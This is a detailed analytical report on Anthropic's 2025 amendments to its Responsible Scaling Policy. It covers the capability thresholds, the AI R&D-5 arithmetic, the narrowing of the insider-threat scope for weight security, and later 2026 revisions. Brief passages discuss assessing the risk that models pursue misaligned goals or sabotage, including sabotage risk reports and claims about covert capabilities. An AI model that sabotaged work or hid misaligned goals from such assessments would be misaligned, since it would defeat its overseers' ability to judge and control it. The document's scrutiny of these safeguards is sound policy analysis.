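# The 2025 amendments to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the narrowing of its insider-threat standard

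## The policy and its security standard before the 2025 changes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic itself writes, applies and amends it. Anthropic (2026) describes it as the framework the company uses to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic amended the policy twice in 2025. Version 2.1, in force from 31 March, revised the levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May, narrowed the set of insiders against whom Anthropic must protect its models from theft.

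Before the 2025 changes, the policy in force was version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Its central promise is that Anthropic will not train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm until it has measures in place that keep the risk acceptable. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) described catastrophic harm as roughly thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

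### How a threshold triggers safeguards

The policy groups safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In early 2025 every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, the baseline, and ASL-3 was the next level up. Each level has a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse of a running model, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both aims of ASL-3, which are to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent their theft.

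A Capability Threshold is a level of model ability, chosen in advance, at which the existing safeguards would leave too much risk. Each threshold has Required Safeguards, the standards Anthropic must meet once a model reaches it.

The clearest example is the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Version 2.0 did not number this threshold, but Anthropic named it CBRN-3 in March 2025, and this report uses that name. To judge a model, Anthropic compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to it and with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attacker has money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. A model that crosses CBRN-3 needs both the ASL-3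 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic reasoned that such a model would enable many more people to cause this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

For the automated AI research threshold, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard but did not require the Deployment Standard.

Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model counts as notably more capable if it represents a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. Staff then assess the model comprehensively. They test versions without the usual safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or break through its safeguards, and they forecast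 how much more capable further work could make it. They then write a Capability Report, in which they must show that the model is still well short of the threshold. If they cannot, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed it.

A model can therefore come under ASL-3 without anyone having shown that it is dangerous. This is roughly what happened with the first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic placed the new model under both ASL-3 standards while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

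Once a model is under ASL-3, Anthropic must provide evidence that its safeguards meet the standard and conduct a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If it cannot do that, it must replace the deployed model with a weaker one or, where security is the problem, delete the model's weights. It must also pause training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place. The wording of that standard therefore matters commercially, because covering more attackers makes the standard harder to meet and these restrictions more likely.

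### Why theft of the weights matters

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND that Anthropic lists among its guidance for ASL-3, examines their theft. Much of its argument concerns the training costs that a thief avoids, which were reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from them. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a US cent for about 750 words of text.

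A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's systems, where the developer cannot monitor it, apply filters or close accounts. The copy keeps the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, but Anthropic thought in 2023 that a thief could almost certainly remove this for less than 1% of the original training cost. No one can recall a leaked model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

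Model weights are easier to guard than know-how. As *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas research techniques spread through code, documents and conversation. But people still have to work with those servers, so insiders remain a risk.

The word "insider" has a broad meaning in ordinary security usage. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts as an insider any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones. The glossary entry *insider*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is narrower and defines an insider as someone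 who is authorised to use a system and uses it in a way that those who granted the authorisation did not approve. Both definitions are based on what an organisation has entrusted to someone, and neither requires an employment contract or technical skill.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff from AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND's report grades security on five levels. Level 2 does not cover insiders, though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 is the first at which a system should be able to thwart them.

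### The ASL-3 Security Standard in early 2025

To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic defined "most" by listing attackers.

| Attacker | Scope in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | In |
| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | In |
| Terrorist organisations | In |
| Corporate espionage teams | In |
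| Anthropic's own employees | In, apart from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | In |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with novel attack chains or through a compromised insider | Out |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build novel attack chains on unknown software flaws | Out |

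An attack chain is the series of steps that takes an intruder from a first foothold to the thing worth stealing. States appear on both sides of the line, and their method decides which. A government that sprays the same malware at thousands of companies is in scope, and the same government is out of scope once it picks Anthropic as its target and designs an attack to fit. (The summary at the front of the policy has the looser phrase "non-state attackers". The list is the better guide.)

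A footnote made an exception for state-compromised insiders, meaning employees whom a government has recruited, coerced or brought under its control. This matched the exclusion of state programmes that work through insiders. All other employees were in scope. Anthropic rewrote the footnote in May 2025.

The one reason Anthropic gave for excluding these groups was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, so the argument depends on that testing. A model just past the CBRN-3 threshold helps a science graduate who could not otherwise build a weapon. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain very little from the same model, and if tests show that it would gain a lot, the model should be under ASL-4 anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it was incomplete in early 2025 because Anthropic had not yet defined the thresholds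 that would require ASL-4. It began to define them in March.

The argument also concerns what thieves could do with a model, not how hard they are to keep out. It assumes that the thief keeps the weights. A state that passed the weights on, or lost them to someone else, would put them within reach of the people the model does help. The standard does not address this case.

The scope of the standard had already changed before 2025. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to security under which non-state attackers were unlikely to succeed in stealing model weights and states could not do so "without significant expense". The 2024 standard has no equivalent of the expense clause. Anthropic recorded the revision as a clarification of which actors were in and out of scope.

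Besides the list of attackers, the standard had four requirements:

- a threat model that links likely attackers to the assets they would go after;
- controls in line with recognised security frameworks, which Anthropic expected to take roughly 5–10% of its employees;
- plans for audits, including independent tests by expert attackers;
- documentation of how models meet the same criteria when they run in a partner's environment.

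The first of the two amendments, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), left both the lists of attackers and the employee footnote unchanged, so the table above remained accurate until 14 May 2025. Version 2.2 still has the same lists in its main text.

### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model is far enough below a threshold and whether the safeguards meet a standard. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, chiefly by making sure that the company designs and implements the policy well. Before going ahead, the two share their decision and the reports behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation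 with the Trust. Where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update.

No one outside this group has to agree to an amendment. Anthropic did commit to seeking outside expert input, to notifying a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2, and to commissioning a third-party review about once a year. But that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. The officers who must judge whether Anthropic meets a standard may also propose an easier one. Outsiders therefore have to judge an amendment from the published record, though this arrangement is not evidence that any particular amendment was bad.

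### The versions, and what an outsider has to ask

Anthropic keeps a public list of every version.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New system of Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New and divided Capability Thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders out of scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard |
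| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite |

Four smaller revisions followed the rewrite, up to version 3.4 in July 2026. Version 2.2 was in force for a little over nine months, the first nine months in which any Anthropic model ran under ASL-3.

Anthropic called both of the 2025 amendments minor. To find out whether they were, an outsider needs answers to these questions:

1. What did the March version change in the thresholds, and did it make stronger safeguards more or less likely to apply?
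2. Which insiders did the May version take out of scope?
3. Does the new definition give a clear answer in a hard case, such as the staff of a cloud provider that hosts the models?
4. What did Anthropic's security controls do about insiders, whatever the standard required?
5. Do the company's reasons for the insider change hold?
6. Was it consistent with the policy to narrow the standard eight days before first applying it to a model?
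7. Did Anthropic disclose the changes in a way that let readers see what had changed and why?

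## What the March 2025 version changed in the capability thresholds

On paper, version 2.1 made stronger safeguards more likely to apply by adding a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme and raising the minimum security for models that could sharply speed up AI progress. But Anthropic no longer expected to go beyond ASL-3 security for a model that could do a junior researcher's job, and it dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had developed models at the current one.

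The rules on testing, deployment and governance stayed the same, so one table can show the differences between version 2.0, which Anthropic published in October 2024, and version 2.1.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help for people with basic technical training | An unnumbered threshold | The same threshold, now called CBRN-3 | Clarifying |
| Weapons help for state programmes | No threshold | CBRN-4, which Anthropic expects to need both ASL-4 standards | Tightening |
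| Security for a model that automates an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 at minimum; Anthropic expects a higher standard | ASL-3 | Loosening of the expectation; same minimum |
| Argument about misaligned goals for such a model | Anthropic expects to require one | Anthropic will write one, with listed contents | Tightening |
| Measure of whether a model automates such a researcher | Performance on representative tasks | No stated measure | Slight loosening |
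| Security for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | ASL-3 at minimum; Anthropic expects a higher standard | ASL-4 at minimum, perhaps higher | Tightening |
| Deadline for describing safeguards | For AI research, when a model reaches an early checkpoint | For every threshold, before training or deploying a model that reaches it | Mixed |
| Thresholds beyond ASL-3 | A promise to define those that trigger ASL-4 | A duty at every upgrade to add any threshold for which the new safeguards would be too weak | Mixed |

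Anthropic promised in both versions to keep assessing whether models could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, but neither version set a capability threshold for them.

### CBRN-4

A model crosses the CBRN-4 threshold if it can substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams. Anthropic's examples of how a model might do this include designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes and dramatically lowering technical barriers. A model meets the more concrete working definition in the policy's appendix if it lifts a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

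CBRN-3 concerns how many people could build a weapon, while CBRN-4 concerns how good a weapon a trained and funded team could build.

The working definition covers only biology, although the threshold's name also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It may also be harder to meet than the general wording. A model that halved the time a state programme needed would greatly speed up an existing process, but it might not make new PhDs as capable as the world's best weapons scientists. Anthropic measures CBRN-3 against the online resources of 2023 but set no baseline for CBRN-4, so two teams of testers could measure the same model's help from different starting points.

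Anthropic expected a model past CBRN-4 to need both ASL-4 standards and planned to describe them in a later update. It never described them in any detail, and when it replaced the policy in February 2026, it wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Version 2.1 describes ASL-4 security only briefly, as a standard that would protect against theft by states. CBRN-4 therefore referred to safeguards that did not yet exist. The threshold still had some force, because Anthropic also committed to describing the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached it.

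CBRN-4 also partly filled a gap in the ASL-3 Security Standard. It gave Anthropic a threshold for testing its claim that a model would not help the states left out of the standard's scope, though only for biological weapons and moderately resourced programmes.

### One research threshold becomes two

Version 2.0 had a single threshold for automated AI research. A model could cross it either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, the growth of effective compute. Anthropic worried that such abilities could speed up AI development beyond its capacity to evaluate the risks.

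These abilities differ greatly. A company that has automated its most junior research jobs still needs senior researchers to choose problems and judge results, so its progress may speed up only a little. A single set of safeguards would probably be too weak for a model that accelerates the whole field or needlessly strict for one that does junior work.

In version 2.1, Anthropic set separate thresholds for two AI R&D abilities. AI R&D-4 is the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 is the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. The numbers are a little misleading because CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 match the safety levels they require, but AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4 security.

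After the split, the minimum security for a model that automates an entry-level researcher was still ASL-3. In version 2.0, Anthropic had also expected the original threshold to need a higher standard, one that protects against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Version 2.1 dropped that expectation for AI R&D-4 and made the higher standard the minimum for AI R&D-5.

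This is a real loosening but a modest one. Someone who read the policy in late 2024 could reasonably have expected Anthropic to guard a model of this kind against state thieves, and from March 2025 could not. But an expectation binds no one, and Anthropic had always been free to decide that ASL-3 was enough. (Whether it is enough depends largely on whether theft is the main danger from such a model, and in May Anthropic argued that it is not.)

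Stronger security does not address the danger that a model itself will pursue goals its developers did not intend, so Anthropic added an "affirmative case", a written argument that this risk is acceptable. The burden of proof is on the company, and it is not enough that nobody has found a problem. At AI R&D-4, the case must identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. It must describe, as relevant, evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and the overall reasoning.

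In version 2.0, Anthropic had only expected to require such a case, so the firm commitment was stricter. But the earlier text also called for a "strong" case, with accountability for both the reasoning and the implementation, and Anthropic removed those words. At AI R&D-5, Anthropic still only expected to require a case.

Anthropic also cut a phrase from the definition of AI R&D-4. In version 2.0, that phrase made performance on representative tasks the measure of full automation. Version 2.1 gives no measure, which leaves more to the company's own judgement. By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to say whether its models had crossed the threshold, though the change probably looked trivial in March 2025.

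Under both versions, Anthropic can quickly rule these thresholds out by showing that a model cannot yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Under version 2.0, once a model reached that checkpoint, Anthropic had to specify the safeguards for AI research in more detail and update its list of thresholds. Anthropic did much of this early, in version 2.1, and replaced the obligation with the general deadline for describing safeguards. The new deadline covers every threshold but allows more time, because a model reaches the checkpoint before it reaches the threshold.

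### The arithmetic behind AI R&D-5

AI R&D-5 is the only threshold that comes with a calculation, which Anthropic carried over unchanged from version 2.0. It starts from the average pace of progress between early 2018 and early 2024, and it combines these estimates:

- The computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year.
- Better algorithms had the same effect as a further 2.8-fold increase a year.
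- Improvements after the main training run had the same effect as a further 3-fold increase a year.

The gains multiply, so the effective compute of the leading models grew by this factor in an average year:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

A year of dramatic acceleration is one that contains two average years of progress. The first average year multiplies effective compute by 35, and the second multiplies the result by 35 again:

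35 × 35 = 1,225

Doubling the pace thus means squaring the yearly factor, which requires much more growth than doubling it to 70. Anthropic rounded the result to about 1,000. This lowers the threshold slightly, since 1,000-fold growth takes about 1.94 years at the average pace, or a little over 23 months.

The estimates affect the threshold more than the rounding does. Anthropic took the figures for computing power and algorithms from published research, but it described the factor of 3 as an informal estimate. Plausible alternatives to that estimate give thresholds that differ fourfold. If the true factor were 2, an average year would bring about 24-fold growth and the threshold would be about 550. If it were 4, the threshold would be about 2,200.

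The calculation also doesn't account for what causes the growth in compute. The threshold is meant to capture a model's ability to accelerate AI progress, but it measures growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, which might belong to a competitor. A competitor could in principle trigger it by buying an extraordinary number of chips, without any help from AI systems doing research. Anthropic corrected this in 2026.

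A projected increase would also count, which makes the test more cautious because Anthropic did not have to wait for the growth to happen.

### Why the higher thresholds had to come first

Anthropic needed thresholds above ASL-3 before it could release a model under that standard. The follow-up assessment must confirm that the model does not need ASL-4 by testing it against the next set of thresholds, and Anthropic may deploy the model only if it is far enough below them.

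Under version 2.0, Anthropic could not make this assessment for weapons. It had promised to test against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying any model past an ASL-3 threshold, but it still called them "forthcoming." Once CBRN-4 existed, Anthropic could complete the procedure, and 52 days after version 2.1 took effect it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The March amendment was therefore both a new safety requirement and a precondition for the company's next major release. The policy worked as intended by forcing Anthropic to do this work before the release.

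The timing of such definitions matters because a company that writes a threshold shortly before a release may already know a good deal about the model it will test, and it has a commercial reason to set the threshold above that model's capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened with CBRN-4. A promise to define thresholds well in advance guards against this, and Anthropic dropped such a promise in the same amendment.

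According to the version 2.1 changelog, Anthropic chose not to keep a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models for the level below. Under that commitment, it would have needed to have the ASL-4 evaluations ready by the time it developed ASL-3 models. Version 2.0 does not contain the commitment in this general form, which suggests that it was left over from the 2023 policy. Version 2.0 contains a narrower promise to define the ASL-4 thresholds, with a warning that they might not cover every risk.

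Anthropic replaced both with a recurring requirement. Whenever it moves a model up to stronger safeguards, it must add to the policy any thresholds for which those safeguards would be insufficient, and then check the model against them. Anthropic reasoned that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so tying them to numbered levels adds needless complexity. It thought reconsidering the whole list at each upgrade was more sensible.

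The observation about levels is fair, since the new AI R&D-4 threshold requires ASL-3 security plus an affirmative case, a combination that matches no single level. That is a reason to stop counting in levels, but it does not explain why Anthropic should define the next thresholds later than before. The company could have promised to define them before it developed a model that might need them, whatever it called them.

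The new duty is broader than anything in version 2.0 because it applies at every upgrade and to every kind of risk. It is weaker than the older commitment in two ways. Anthropic can now do the work in parallel with an upgrade, when the model already exists, and it promises thresholds rather than evaluations. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, and turning that description into a test with a clear result has proved harder than writing it. How Anthropic announced the change also drew criticism in the press.

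### Ruling out AI R&D-4

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published its determination that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given the same warning about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

If Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the policy requires the company to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic took a middle course by committing, when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a "sabotage risk report" for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published a version of the report for Opus 4.6 alongside its determination.

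This made little practical difference to the policy. Anthropic had been running its relevant models under ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, so AI R&D-4 would have added only the affirmative case about misaligned goals, and a sabotage risk report covers much of the same material. But the company wrote the report under a separate commitment and kept its official finding that the model was below the threshold. That finding rested on judgements that Anthropic itself considered too subjective, and outsiders had no stated measure to check them against.

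### How Anthropic replaced the thresholds in 2026

Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the numbered thresholds. Anthropic explained that pre-set capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such long studies finish.

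The company also conceded that the safeguards it had in mind for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic carried over the substance of the 2025 thresholds to varying degrees. CBRN-4 became a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and no longer covers radiological or nuclear ones. AI R&D-5 became a threshold for automated research in key domains. AI R&D-4 has no direct successor, but a new sabotage threshold covers its concern with misaligned goals. The new threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly do irreversible damage. It is easier to apply than AI R&D-4 because it doesn't require deciding whether a model equals a junior researcher.

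The larger change was to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and declined to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers have security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to help policymakers detect and respond to the threats, whereas in version 2.1 it had expected to need ASL-4.

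Anthropic revised the definitions again in May 2026, when it rewrote the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3. In version 3.0, that threshold had covered models that significantly help threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording, as given in version 3.4, covers models that can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier. With such a model, a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon's consequences need only match those of COVID-19. This is close to the March 2025 working definition of CBRN-4, but it adds the baseline that CBRN-4 lacked by making the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

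The research threshold changed more often.

| Version | In force from | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (AI R&D-5) | 31 March 2025 | The effective training compute of the world's most capable model grows about 1,000-fold in a year |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress runs at double the rate expected without AI's help |
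| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without AI's help |

In version 3.1, Anthropic kept the squaring rule but illustrated it with smaller numbers. If progress normally brings a 9-fold gain in a year, doubling the rate would bring about an 81-fold gain. The doubling now counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

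The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. Under the April wording, steady or slowing overall progress could have counted as a crossing if it was still much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the gains from AI, and the threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI progress begins to accelerate itself. Anthropic acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

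The sabotage reports became a regular publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expands version 2.1's affirmative case into eight numbered claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

The same report put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two, below the research threshold. METR, a non-profit evaluator that had seen a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers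 at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

Five days after that review, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic explains that it based this determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. The threshold's wording allows this, as the word "projected" in AI R&D-5 would have. Outsiders cannot check the judgement, because the filing does not identify the models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

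This does not show that AI R&D-5 has been crossed, since the baselines differ. But the consequences would have been quite different under the 2025 text, which made ASL-4 security the minimum. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious research into security, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and better testing of its safeguards. It must delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It is unclear whether that duty has begun, because the November determination is about future models and Anthropic does not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

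## Which insiders the May 2025 version took out of scope

In the May amendment, Anthropic rewrote one footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard and left the capability thresholds unchanged. The new footnote excluded from scope every insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. The old one had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Outsiders cannot tell how many people the change affected, because Anthropic published neither a headcount nor a description of those systems.

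Insiders who are out of scope are still subject to some controls. Even the ASL-2 baseline requires Anthropic to run an insider risk programme that ties people's access to their jobs. To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic must show that it is highly protected against the attackers in scope. The May 2025 amendment removed employees who already worked with the weights from that group.

### How the wording changed

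Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with insiders by listing measures. At ASL-3, the company would strengthen its insider threat programme with multi-party controls, which stop any one person from carrying out a sensitive action alone, and encourage staff to report risks. Staff would access the model weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and would know that the company monitored their activity. A security red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, would help test for insider threats.

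Anthropic did not name any group of insiders that these measures had to stop, or any that were out of scope. Its definition of non-state attackers mentioned hackers, terrorists and industrial spies but not employees. Readers could therefore ask whether the company had the promised controls, but they had no stated test of whether those controls were strong enough.

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped most of the specific measures and instead listed the attackers it had to withstand, including "internal employees". A footnote said that Anthropic would mitigate "most insider risk" but put "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope. The footnote was number 12 in version 2.0 and number 11 in version 2.1, with the same wording. Anthropic kept multi-party control of the weights in the ASL-3 plans it published on its website in October 2024, but it described those plans as non-binding.

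The old exclusion covered only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and controlled by a state. Anthropic defined neither condition, but "highly sophisticated" ordinarily means skilled, as a trained agent who knows how to avoid detection would be. An engineer who wanted to sell the weights for his own profit was in scope, regardless of his skill or access.

In version 2.2, Anthropic put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope, so either condition is now enough. It also dropped "highly" and gave "sophisticated" a new definition:

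- A basic insider does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

Anthropic also narrowed what it promises to mitigate, from "most insider risk" to "basic insider risk". The first phrase refers to a share of the risk, and the second to a group of people. If most of the risk comes from the few employees who work with the weights, a company could cover nearly all of its staff and still leave most of the insider risk uncovered.

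The footnote's last sentence also became vaguer. Anthropic had promised to strengthen these protections as part of preparing for ASL-4, and it now promises to do so while preparing for unspecified "higher security levels".

### Who was covered before and after

| Access to systems that process model weights | Does the insider act for a state? | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
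| None, and cannot request it | No | In | In |
| Can request time-limited access | No | In | Out |
| Persistent | No | In | Out |
| Any of the above | Yes | Out if highly sophisticated, otherwise unclear | Out |

The unclear entry comes from an inconsistency in the older versions. Suppose a foreign intelligence service blackmails an office assistant into plugging a device into a colleague's computer. The assistant is not highly sophisticated, so the footnote in version 2.1 left him in scope. But the main text excluded state programmes that target the company through "insider compromise", which describes this attack. Version 2.2 puts both the service and the assistant out of scope. For insiders who work for a state, the amendment mostly removed a contradiction.

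The change is in the second and third rows, which cover people without government backing who have access or can ask for it. They might want money, hold a grudge, or believe that the public should have the model. All of them were in scope until 14 May 2025.

The basic insiders who remain in scope must first obtain access that the company never gave them, for example by stealing a colleague's credentials or exploiting a badly configured server. Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 protections lists this kind of attack, known as privilege escalation, among the six it considered. A thief who misuses access the company gave him can skip that step, and he is an insider in NIST's sense. Version 2.2 excludes this typical insider from scope for theft of the weights, so the insiders it still covers are the ones who most resemble outside intruders.

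After May 2025, a company could meet the ASL-3 Security Standard without being able to stop the insiders best placed to steal a model. Such a company would fall short of level 3 on RAND's scale.

### "Sophisticated" refers to access

The new definition departs from the everyday meaning of "sophisticated" by classifying insiders according to whether they can request access rather than how skilled they are. A research engineer who joined last week and knows nothing about covering her tracks is a sophisticated insider if she can request access, while a colleague with twenty years' experience of breaking into computer systems is a basic insider if he can't. The term could therefore describe much of a research department, though readers told only that Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" will probably imagine a few highly skilled spies.

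There is a good argument for sorting people by access. Anthropic can check who has permission to use a system, whereas a standard that depends on an undefined level of skill at theft is hard to audit. In that respect, the new footnote is more precise than the old one. Its main problems are the label and the breadth of the category.

The exclusion extends to people who have never used the systems, because an employee counts as sophisticated if she can request access, even if no one has ever approved a request. This part of the definition may matter more than the part about persistent access. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to model weights with temporary access. By the time it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic required anyone who needed the weights to ask each time, and the permission expired automatically. In a company that works this way, many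 of the people who handle the weights have no standing access to them, so the exclusion would not cover them without the words about requests.

The two definitions also overlap. A researcher who can request access but has no approved request today counts as a basic insider, whom Anthropic must protect against, because she lacks persistent or time-limited access. She also counts as a sophisticated insider, whom Anthropic does not have to protect against, because she can request access. Anthropic almost certainly meant the second definition to apply, since the words about requests would otherwise have very little effect. But a security standard should state its limit clearly enough that readers don't have to infer it.

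The change also makes the standard's scope depend on Anthropic's internal permissions. If the company allows another team to request access to the weights, everyone on that team falls out of scope, and Anthropic does not have to amend the policy or tell the public. Wider access makes theft easier, yet it reduces the number of insiders the company must be able to stop. There is no evidence that Anthropic has widened access for that reason, but a well-designed standard would become more demanding as more people gained access.

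### The main text still includes employees

Anthropic changed the footnote but not the sentence it is attached to, which still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope. The table of thresholds describes the ASL-3 Security Standard as protection against theft by "non-state adversaries", which would naturally include an employee who steals a model for himself. A reader who skipped the footnotes would conclude that the standard covers all of Anthropic's staff.

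Lawyers usually resolve such conflicts by letting the specific provision override the general one, so the footnote would override the general wording. Anthropic reads the policy this way too. The report it published with Claude Opus 4 repeats the policy's list of attackers in scope but replaces "internal employees" with "basic insiders", although an appendix reprints the standard with the original words. The report also refers readers to version 2.2 for "further discussion" of the difference between basic and sophisticated insiders, but the only discussion there is the footnote's two definitions.

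Anthropic's general reason for excluding some attackers is that testing should confirm the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That reason does not fit insiders either, since it is much less plausible for an employee than for a state. Many employees of an AI company have the basic technical background that CBRN-3 describes. If a model can help people with that background build a weapon, it can help an engineer who steals it and anyone the engineer sells it to.

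No test of the model could therefore justify excluding insiders, though testing might justify excluding states. The case for excluding insiders depends entirely on the reasons Anthropic gave in the changelog, which concern how much insider theft adds to the overall risk.

### How many people the exclusion covers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, was the first prominent critic of the change. On 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, he pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" are or what fraction of employees could get access to them. He also doubted that the change was small.

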